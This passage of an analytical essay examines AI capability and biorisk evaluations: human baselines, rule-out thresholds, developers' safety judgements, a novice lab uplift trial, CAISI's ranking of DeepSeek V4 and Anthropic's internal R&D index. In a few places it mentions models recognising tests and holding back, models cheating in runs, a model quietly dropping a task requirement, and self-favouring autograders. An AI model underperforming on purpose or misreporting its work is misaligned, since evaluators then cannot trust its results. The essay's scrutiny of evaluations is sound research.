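- the number of trials per item, and whether the score is a mean, a majority vote or pass@k
- each change to the prompts, the reason for it and its effect on the results
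- any sign in the model's output that it knew it was in a test, because this may change its behaviour.

The network also suggests scanning the records of each run for cheating. A faulty installation can weaken a model without anyone noticing, so evaluators should compare early results with published scores. A private test that only one organisation has run has no published scores, but the evaluator can still run a public benchmark on the same installation.

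The network's advice on prompts depends on the evaluator's aim. An evaluator who wants to know whether a prompt suits one model better than another should give both the same prompt. To find out what a model can do, the evaluator should adapt the prompt to the model, because a poor result with an unsuitable prompt reveals little about its capability. By that standard, Opus 4's 0.355 is weak evidence about the model's limits. With either aim, the marking should be the same for every model.

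*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to make clear whether a result represents a single trial or a user who asks the same thing in hundreds of ways, as someone seeking harmful help might. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) proposes replacing a single safety score with a table, with a column for each set-up in which people will use the model. The same layout would suit capability tests, with one column for the model alone and others for the model with tools or with many attempts.

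One of the network's recommendations is hard to follow on a small private test. The network suggests using two to five items for first experiments and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% of the items for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. On a test of 33 questions, that would leave 7 to 10 for the final score. If the model got 5 out of 8 right, the 95% interval would run from about 31% to 86%. An evaluator who tunes on all 33 questions gets a narrower interval, but around a score that is probably too high. Tuning the prompts on similar public questions would avoid both problems, as long as the prompts also work on the private ones.

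## What is the score compared with, and what does it rule out?

Readers can interpret a test score only by comparing it with another, even if the test was run carefully. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six tests related to chemical and biological misuse only with those of other Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model did somewhat better than its predecessors, but not whether any of them was good at the subject. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the other three.

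One of these comparisons is unfair to the experts, because they took the harder, multiple-response form of the virology test while Gemini took the single-choice form. Gemini would probably have done much worse on the harder form, as o3 did. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists a "multi-select" virology test, so OpenAI appears to have since moved to the harder form.

### Who the humans were

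The expert score on that virology test is probably the most widely used human baseline in this field. Epoch AI quotes the test's makers, who found that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen experts took only portions of the test.

The expert baseline is demanding because the experts answered questions from their own specialities. But it is an average of individual scores, so it is easier to beat than a team of specialists, which a real laboratory could consult. In May 2026, Hindustan Times reported that the latest models scored 55% to 61%, about level with teams of top virologists. A developer could therefore truthfully describe a score of 59% as more than two and a half times the expert average or as roughly what a good team achieves.

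Anthropic gives more detail about the people whose scores it compared with Claude Opus 5's on an RNA task from Dyno Therapeutics. Since 2018, Dyno has given the task to 57 people from what Anthropic calls the "leading edge" of the American labour market for machine learning in biology. They were meant to spend no more than two to three hours on it, and Opus 5 had two hours of tool use. Dyno graded both with the same rubric. Anthropic calls the people "candidates" and mentions incentives, so they probably had a reason to try hard, which isn't always true of volunteers. One weakness is that people who took the test in 2018 had older software than those who took it last year.

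Anthropic had the full range of human scores, so it could set two benchmarks. To pass the lower one, a model's average score had to exceed the 75th percentile of participants. To pass the higher one, it had to exceed the best participant's score. Opus 5 passed the lower benchmark on both parts of the task. Anthropic also ran a version in which the model received eight graded reports from earlier attempts and 24 hours of tool use. Anthropic didn't compare those results with the human scores because no participant had such help.

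Human averages have margins of error too. Suppose experts' scores on a test typically differ from their average by 15 percentage points (an invented figure). With 36 experts, the 95% interval around the average extends about 5 points either way. With five experts, it extends about 19 points, so a model that "matches experts" might score well above or below the profession's average.

If the concern is that a model might help novices, the relevant comparison is between novices with the model and novices without it, rather than between the model and experts. The difference between the two groups' results is called uplift. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) makes this point, and takes the internet as the most accessible alternative to a model. A model can beat every expert on a test and still give little uplift, for instance because novices don't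 know what to ask it.

### Earlier models as the comparison

Comparing a model with its predecessor is easy, and if the test hasn't changed, its difficulty is the same for both. But a higher score doesn't necessarily mean greater ability. On the biorisk questions where GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3%, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%, Infobae reports. The gap doesn't show that GPT-Rosalind-6, the biology version, knows more biology, because the two models have the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and OpenAI added no training data for the biology version. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions, about three times as many as GPT-Rosalind-6.

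A comparison with an earlier model also depends on whether that model was judged correctly. Suppose a developer judges one model safe, and each of its next ten models scores three points higher than the last. Each report could accurately describe the new model as comparable to a safe predecessor, yet the score would have risen by 30 points without anyone reconsidering the first judgment. Comparing every model with a fixed score, such as an expert's, prevents this.

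### How a test rules something out

A threshold determines what decision follows from a comparison. Many misuse tests use rule-out thresholds, which are based on a skill that the dangerous activity requires but that isn't enough on its own. For example, a model that can't answer basic virology questions is unlikely to guide anyone through advanced virology work, but one that answers them correctly may still be no use in a laboratory.

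In this invented example, a dangerous model passes an easy test 95% of the time and a harmless one passes it 60% of the time. Before the test, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. Out of 1,000 such models, 190 of the 200 dangerous ones and 480 of the 800 harmless ones would pass, so a model that passes has a 190/670, or about 28%, chance of being dangerous. Only 10 dangerous models and 320 harmless ones would fail, so the chance after a fail is 10/330, or about 3%.

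The general rule is

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if dangerous) / P(result if harmless).

A pass multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and a fail multiplies them by 0.05/0.40, or one eighth. So failing an easy test is strong evidence that the model is harmless, while passing one is only weak evidence that it is dangerous.

The table adds two invented variations. In one, poor prompts or missing tools turn a quarter of all passes into fails. In the other, the test is hard.

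| Test | Dangerous model passes | Harmless model passes | Probability of danger after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Easy, with a poor set-up | 71% | 45% | 28% | 12% |
| Hard | 70% | 5% | 78% | 7% |

Poor elicitation doesn't affect what a pass means here, but it makes a fail much less reassuring. The hard test is much better at showing that a model is dangerous and somewhat worse at showing that it isn't.

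The result also depends on the initial probability. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 60% chance that the model is dangerous will still put the chance at 16% after it fails the easy test. Two people can therefore accept the same score and reasoning but disagree about whether the model is safe to release.

Passing several tests is stronger evidence than passing one, especially if the tests aren't closely related. If a model passed three tests like the easy one, and the results were independent, the probability of danger would rise from 20% to about 50%. If all three measured the same textbook knowledge, it would rise only to about 28%. Readers of a summary usually can't tell which case applies, because they can't compare the questions.

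As models improve, harmless ones begin to pass an easy test nearly as often as dangerous ones, and a pass then carries almost no information. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, Anthropic said it no longer considered its LAB-Bench questions valid for ruling anything out. It also described the virology test as saturated when Claude Opus 4 passed the expert average. Epoch AI thought this was probably a mistake, since the highest score at the time was only 43.8%. Both views are defensible, because once every new model beats the expert average, that threshold can't rule anything out, but the test can still show differences between models, as the higher scores of 2026 confirm.

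### Why Anthropic could not rule out the higher risk level

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for the first time. These are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain or make weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic called the step precautionary. It didn't claim that Opus 4 could give that much help, but wrote that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for this model, although it had been for earlier ones.

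Part of the evidence was the virology test, on which Claude had gone from below the experts to comfortably above them within a year. Anthropic had also run trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and Anthropic reports that the groups with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors. Anthropic acknowledges that the trials didn't measure access to materials, practical skill or persistence.

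The threshold in this trial is hard to interpret. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic expressed it as a fivefold improvement on the internet group, which scored 25%, so reaching it would take a score of 125%. If a plan can't score more than 100%, the largest possible improvement is fourfold and no model could reach the threshold. Anthropic may have used a scale that goes higher, but it didn't publish the range. It should have, because an unreachable threshold would make every result look reassuring, and publishing the range wouldn't help an attacker.

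Despite such gaps, Epoch AI concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in taking a precaution, because the tests left open the possibility that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. It did not think the tests gave strong evidence that models could do this.

A simple calculation supports that reasoning. Suppose applying the safeguards causes a loss of one unit, and releasing a dangerous model without them causes a loss of 20 (invented figures again). The developer should then apply them whenever the probability of danger is above 5%. In the easy-test example, that probability is 20% before testing and 28% after a pass, so the developer would apply the safeguards in both cases. Only a fail, which lowers the probability to 3%, would change the decision. If the set-up was poor, even a fail would leave the probability at 12%, and the developer should keep the safeguards.

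### Do the results support the developers' conclusions?

Critics have objected most when a developer reported high scores but still concluded that its model was below the dangerous level. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats but could not yet do so. On the tests for which OpenAI gave an expert score, o3 matched or beat the experts. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet consistently get users past the main bottlenecks, but it did not compare the model with people. Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4 under its lower level of safeguards partly because it was weaker than Opus 4, but that comparison doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was weak enough for those safeguards.

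A high score on a knowledge test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, as the arithmetic above shows. But it never lowers the probability of danger either, so developers who claim that a high-scoring model is safe need other evidence. The developers had some, such as attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the models, but they published too little of it for outsiders to judge whether it outweighed the scores.

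The criticism therefore seems right about the reports, though it doesn't show that the models were dangerous. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three reports they examined gave concrete conditions under which the developer would abandon its conclusion. Epoch AI found no clear thresholds for individual tests in the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Without such thresholds, a reader can't tell whether a score ten points higher would have changed the developer's conclusion.

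OpenAI soon adopted a precautionary approach similar to Anthropic's. In its report on GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that it had "decided to treat" gpt-5-thinking as having High capability in biology and chemistry, as it had with ChatGPT agent.

### Thresholds and judgement in the 2026 reports

Anthropic now publishes what it calls benchmarks of notable capability. For the virology test, the benchmark is still the expert average of 22.1%. Claude Opus 5 scored 59%, Mythos 5 56%, Opus 4.8 47% and Sonnet 5 45%. All four scores are more than double the benchmark, so it no longer distinguishes between the models, and Anthropic doesn't rely on it to do so. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model can significantly help with known chemical and biological weapons, and it treats all four as if they can.

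The harder decision is whether a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which it does if it could replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic used two tests, the RNA task and another prediction task from Dyno, and Opus 5 exceeded a benchmark of notable capability on both. Its results were similar to those of Mythos 5 and in places slightly better. Anthropic still decided that Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold and was less capable in this area than Mythos 5.

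The reason was a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in a single run. An early version of Opus 5 had two runs at different effort settings. In one, it dropped the requirement that the proteins not bind to the second target and delivered 17 unranked designs, and in the other it delivered nothing. According to Anthropic, it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

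Anthropic has a reasonable argument for this kind of holistic judgement. Its automated tests are short, with clear goals and careful preparation to bring out the model's best performance, whereas real research is long and messy, so a model may do well on the tests and badly at research. But three runs are very few, and the tested version of Opus 5 wasn't the final one. If Opus 5 completed such a project half the time, it would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. Short tests could also understate risk, since Anthropic says they may miss risks that come from better general research skills.

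A holistic judgement is also hard to prove wrong, because almost any model has weaknesses that someone can cite after seeing a high score. Anthropic could reduce this problem by stating beforehand what result would change its mind, such as a model delivering all 30 designs in at least three of ten runs. This threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but readers could hold Anthropic to it, and it would reveal nothing hazardous.

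Developers can also change their thresholds. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that significantly help threat actors, and now covers only those that can replace world-leading specialists, so it is harder to reach. Anthropic describes the change as a revision in its policy but as a clarification in its Opus 4.8 report. Two reports that say "threshold not crossed" may therefore be referring to different thresholds.

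OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, as High in biology and chemistry, one level below Critical. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that scores on the tests for High fell slightly compared with earlier results, while scores on the tests for Critical rose slightly. He doubted that the model deserved the Critical level but wasn't confident, partly because it might have recognised the tests and held back. The slight fall is no reason to lower the classification, because scoring a little lower on a test the model has already passed doesn't mean failing it.

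In independent tests, SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models but no distinct step up in biological capability (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The tests included a version without biological safeguards. The finding supports OpenAI's decision to leave the level unchanged, but because it is a comparison with earlier models, it is not evidence that the original level was right.

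### From a score to a laboratory

This reasoning assumes some link between test scores and what people can do with a model. The best direct evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group had only the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together model the production of a virus.

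The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI help did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on the virology test and ProtocolQA. Several had beaten the experts on such tests, yet the models didn't measurably help novices finish the work. A model can therefore score high on these tests and still give little practical uplift, as the logic of rule-out tests would suggest.

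The trial doesn't rule out uplift. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. At the upper end, AI help would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because far fewer people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

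Measures of partial progress were more favourable to the models. People with AI help did better on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. With AI, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. A later analysis pooled the tasks and estimated about a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis is weaker evidence than the main result because Hong and colleagues chose it after the trial, but it suggests a modest benefit rather than none.

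Some of the study's conditions could have hidden a larger effect. Participants had only four hours of training with the models, and 40% of those in the AI group never uploaded an image. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, though. Other conditions made the work easier than a real attempt, since the laboratory was already equipped and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

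Part of the gap between scores and practice may arise before any lab work begins. Hindustan Times cites a study by Scale AI's research division in which biology novices with AI help scored 28% on the virology test. That is about half of what the latest models scored alone, though the novices may have used older models. A model's own score can therefore overstate how well a novice would do with its help, even on the same test.

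The most important limitation is the age of the models. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 only in the last weeks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations and notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND. They looked closely at one task that began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely at a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who reached that step, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 as choosing correctly, but many of these had requested several options, including the right one, and then used a wrong one. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

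That makes the success rate at the practical stage 41% instead of 21%. Lack of manual skill was therefore probably less of an obstacle than the original figures suggested, and bad advice from the models was more of one. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift.

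Their comparison of old and new models measures the quality of the advice. Only another, much larger laboratory trial could measure what novices achieve with that advice. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

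## How reliable are rankings and trends built on hidden tests?

In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on nine benchmarks. CAISI (2026) called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated but placed it about eight months behind the American frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 performing about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found V4 weaker mainly on tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported. Two of these were held out: PortBench, which CAISI built, and the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which a few outside parties may have seen.

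A difference of six months could matter for policy. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, arguing that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead China's. A government that accepted this argument would need to know whether the lead was two months or eight.

### From nine tests to one number

CAISI combined the results with a method based on item response theory, which comes from educational testing and estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. In CAISI's version, each AI model has one capability level, θ, and each task has one difficulty level, δ. The model solves the task with probability

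p = σ(θ − δ) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's odds of success, p/(1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the ratio depends only on the difference in their capabilities and is the same for every task.

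CAISI reports capability on a scale where every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scores 1,260 and V4 scores 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and V4's are 1 to 12.5, or a success rate of about 7%. CAISI later described the scale as a tenfold change in odds for every 400 points, which makes the factor about 14 and still gives V4 a success rate of about 7%.

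| GPT-5.5 solves a task | V4 should solve it |
|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 89% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 80% | 24% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 1% |

These predictions apply to single tasks and are wrong for a benchmark's total score. Suppose GPT-5.5 has a 95% chance of solving each task in half of a benchmark and a 50% chance of solving each of the rest. Its total would be about 73% and V4's about 34%. The odds of those totals differ by a factor of only about five, compared with 12.5 on each task.

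To convert points into months, CAISI compares V4 with earlier American models. GPT-5, released about eight months before V4, performed about as well. V4's score is 800 points, with a 95% interval of ±28. If the American frontier rose by about 460 points in those eight months, or nearly 60 a month, 28 points equal about two weeks of progress. The interval does not include the uncertainty from the choice of tests, which is much larger.

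### Where the gap comes from

CAISI published these scores, in per cent. It had technical problems running GPT-5.4 mini on ARC-AGI-2.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| PortBench (software, held out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, held out) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
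| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 34 points on PortBench, 33 on ARC-AGI-2 and 39 on the hacking test. On the other six tests, it leads by an average of 4 points.

CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain. ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning in the table, so it counts as much as the three mathematics tests together. With these weights, GPT-5.5's average lead is 20 points, but it would be 14 if all nine tests counted equally. PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking test account for almost nine tenths of the 20 points. This calculation is approximate because CAISI's full analysis covered 16 benchmarks and 35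 models.

CAISI ran V4 on only some of the 285 hacking challenges and used its statistical model to estimate the result for the full set. V4's 32% score is therefore partly a prediction, which rests on the assumption that one capability level describes V4 well.

### Why V4 did worse on some tests

One explanation is that DeepSeek trained V4 on the public tests or on very similar material. The comparison with Opus 4.6 fits this. On the six tests at the bottom of the table, V4 leads Opus 4.6 by less than a point on average, but it trails by 16 points on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2.

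However, GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model, has almost the same profile as V4, scoring 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and only 41% on PortBench. American models can also rank differently on the two tests. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by 87.1% to 81.0% on SWE-Bench Verified but loses by 60.7% to 78.0% on PortBench. Treating V4's pattern as proof of training on the test would therefore mean suspecting OpenAI and Anthropic as well.

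V4's largest deficit is also on a test that isn't held out. Its hacking challenges come from a platform that Arizona State University developed, and CAISI now describes the benchmark as public. The gap between models is just as clear on ExploitBench, another public hacking test, where GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, scored 21.4%, against 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview.

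A second possibility is that the public tests are too easy to show the gap. All four models score at least 90% on the mathematics tests, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* points out that questions nearly every model passes do little to distinguish between models. This explains V4's small deficit in mathematics, and perhaps on GPQA Diamond. It doesn't explain the small deficits on SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience, where GPT-5.5 scores about 80% and V4 is only 5 to 7 points behind, unless many of the remaining questions are faulty or extremely hard. Easy tests also can't explain why a weaker model would score higher, though V4's leads over Opus 4.6 are small enough to be chance.

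The tests also require different skills. In PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, which involves building and checking a whole piece of software. SWE-Bench Verified requires a fix to a specific reported issue. A model can be excellent at school mathematics problems with short answers and poor at long technical work, in which case a single capability level averages two quite different results. Statistical models with several capability levels can represent this difference, but CAISI chose the simplest version because it predicts well and is easy to use.

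The set-up could also have held V4 back. CAISI ran V4 on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's GPQA Diamond score, so a faulty installation is unlikely. But GPQA doesn't involve tools. On each software and hacking test, CAISI gave every model the same token budget and the same agent program, which lets a model run commands and read the results. The budget and the program may have suited some models better than others. V4 came within 7 points of GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified with the same program and half the budget, so the program probably isn't the main reason for the 34-point gap on PortBench.

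Prompts can affect scores even on simple tests. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on the mathematics benchmarks using a prompt from the model's developer, Z.ai. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower, a larger difference than most of the gaps between leading models on those tests.

Differences in the skills tested probably explain most of the pattern, because large gaps also appear on public tests of hacking and GPT-5.4 mini has the same strengths and weaknesses as V4. Training on public tests may explain some of the contrast between SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench. To separate these explanations, CAISI could write new problems in the style of SWE-Bench Verified and keep them private. If V4 fell much further behind GPT-5.5 on those than on the public ones, familiarity with the public problems would be the likely reason.

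Outsiders can't fully check the claim that V4 is level with GPT-5, because CAISI's table doesn't include GPT-5. They can find some of its scores in an earlier report, in which CAISI (2025) evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. The two reports have four benchmarks in common:

| Benchmark | GPT-5, December 2025 report | V4, May 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63.0 | 74 |
| GPQA | 86.9 | 90 |
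| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 97 |
| SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 96 |

V4 is ahead on all four. CAISI may have changed its prompts or budgets between the reports, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, if the models are level overall, GPT-5 must have done better on other tests, presumably the hacking and held-out ones. The estimate that V4 is eight months behind the frontier therefore depends heavily on the tests that outsiders know least about.

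### Is CAISI a neutral judge?

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It contrasts the widening gap CAISI reports with an index from the company Artificial Analysis, on which the gap has stayed roughly constant. Critics have some reason for suspicion, because CAISI's announcement of its first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". Critics also can't check whether PortBench's tasks are fair, because nobody outside CAISI can inspect them.

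CAISI wrote that it had committed to its benchmark suite in advance and had not selected tests based on results. If so, it couldn't have dropped tests on which V4 did well, but it could still have favoured American models when it put the suite together. Its 2025 evaluation had already found that DeepSeek was furthest behind in software engineering and hacking, and two of the tests that produced the large gaps in 2026 are new CAISI tests in those fields. There are also good reasons to test these skills, because they matter for security and the economy.

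GPT-5.4 mini scored three points below V4 on PortBench, which is evidence against a crude bias toward American models. There could still be a subtler bias. For example, CAISI might have fixed problems with the agent program when they affected American models but missed similar ones that affected V4. Outsiders would need the records of the runs to find out.

In May, CAISI promised an in-depth description of PortBench. In July, it disclosed that the score is the maximum percentage of hidden test cases that the rewritten program passes. It didn't say whether "maximum" means the best of several attempts, or how many programs the benchmark contains. V4's 44% therefore isn't the share of programs it rewrote successfully. All of its programs might have passed some tests and failed others, which would make them of little use.

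The July report also gives margins of error. V4 scored 43.8 ± 5.4 on PortBench and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0 ± 2.6. If those are standard errors, as in the report's charts, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 22 to 46 points, so the gap is real but its size is uncertain.

A full description may not appear soon. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre, now renamed, had stopped publishing its research. Former officials told the AP that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. These changes make it harder for outsiders to follow up on the V4 results, but they came after the evaluation, so they are not evidence that the results were biased.

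### What later evaluations changed

In July 2026, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, so the lag had apparently shrunk from eight months to six. But GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, slightly below V4, and the two models were within a few points on all the public tests of software, science and mathematics. GLM-5.2 did better at hacking, scoring 39% to V4's 32%.

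CAISI had also changed the suite. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done badly, and added ExploitBench, for which it has no V4 score. Item response theory can place models on one scale even if they took different tests, as long as enough tests overlap. The result still depends on which skills the tests cover, so an outsider can't tell how much of the two-month change came from the new suite rather than the new model.

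Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released that same month, ranked very differently on different tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps) on Arena, where people compare models' answers. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 well below the leading American models at hacking. K3 did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

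Both rankings can be right, because a model can build attractive web pages and still be poor at breaking into browsers. K3's overall hacking score was less certain than the other models' because it came from ExploitBench alone, and all 41 tasks involve the same component of the Chrome browser. UK AISI and CAISI gave K3 a wider interval, but an interval based on one kind of task can't show how K3 would do on others. Even on a public test, a model's score can vary slightly when the test is repeated. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint one.

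Other organisations mostly find a lag of several months too. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* collected estimates from three to nine months in late 2026. CAISI's estimate of eight months is at the high end but not an outlier.

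The direction of the trend is less clear than the ranking. The Decoder reads CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, while Artificial Analysis showed a steady one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that UK AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Part of the disagreement may come from whether the gap is measured in months or points. If the leader improves by 30 points a month and later by 60 (invented figures), a steady lag of eight months doubles from 240 points to 480.

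Points from different scales aren't interchangeable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the top Anthropic model 79 points ahead of the top DeepSeek model on Arena in March 2026. On the usual scale for such ratings, that means people prefer the Anthropic model's answer about 61% of the time. This preference rate has no fixed relation to the odds of solving a task, so the 79 points can't be compared directly with CAISI's 460. An index can also change its method, as Artificial Analysis did in autumn 2026. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on some of the added tests.

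### Trends measured inside a company

An evaluator outside the AI companies can at least test rival models in the same way, but some trends concern work that only the company can see. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from within the companies. The argument is sound, but outsiders must then rely on a company to choose the tasks, write the rating rule and apply it.

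Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the best-known example. In September 2026, the company announced that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models produced the ratings.

The most natural explanation for the rise is that Claude got better at research, or at least that staff trusted it with more, but three other things could also raise such an index.

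The reported rise may come from a change in the rater. If the true share in August was 10%, a rater that wrongly counted 18% of the remaining work as led by Claude would report 26%. Autograders tend to favour their own model's output, so errors in this direction are plausible, though 18% would be a high error rate. Having the same rater mark the work from both months, with people checking a sample, would show whether the rater had become more likely to credit Claude.

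The mix of work may have changed as well. Suppose Claude leads half of all small coding jobs and no long experiments in both February and August. If small jobs grow from 2% to 52% of all jobs because they have become cheap, the index rises from 1% to 26% without any gain in ability. This shift would affect an index weighted by the number of jobs more than one weighted by the hours a person would need.

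A cut-off can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose each piece of work gets a score for Claude's contribution, the scores follow a bell curve, and Claude "leads" whenever the score is above a fixed line. Moving the curve up by about 1.7 standard deviations raises the share of work Claude leads from 1% to 26%. An equal move beforehand would have raised the share from almost nothing to 1%, and another afterwards would raise it to about 85%. The curve moves by the same amount each time, but a chart of the share would look flat and then rise sharply. A reader who sees only the share can't tell whether research ability accelerated in 2026 or improved steadily until it reached the line.

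Such effects probably don't explain all of the jump from under 1% to 26%. The jump is good evidence that Claude's role in Anthropic's research grew, but weak evidence of how fast its ability grew. It is even weaker evidence about the speed of research, because Claude could lead a quarter of the work while the slowest steps still depend on people or computing power.

OpenAI has published a chart of its models' performance on real research tasks from inside the company. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads it as flat. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's index, which measures who does the work rather than how often a model succeeds at a set of tasks. A flat line is also ambiguous when the tasks are hidden. The models may have stopped improving at this kind of work, OpenAI may have replaced solved tasks with harder ones, or the pass mark may be too strict to register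 partial improvement. Naam's reading is a reasonable check on claims of an explosion, but he would need to know that the tasks and marking had stayed the same before treating the line as a measure of progress.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for NIST, show how explicit statistical models can estimate the difficulty of test items and separate the sources of variation in scores. Applying such a model to an internal index could help separate a change in the work from a change in Claude. The model would need tasks or raters that stay the same over time, which only the company can provide.

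### How far to trust self-reported scores

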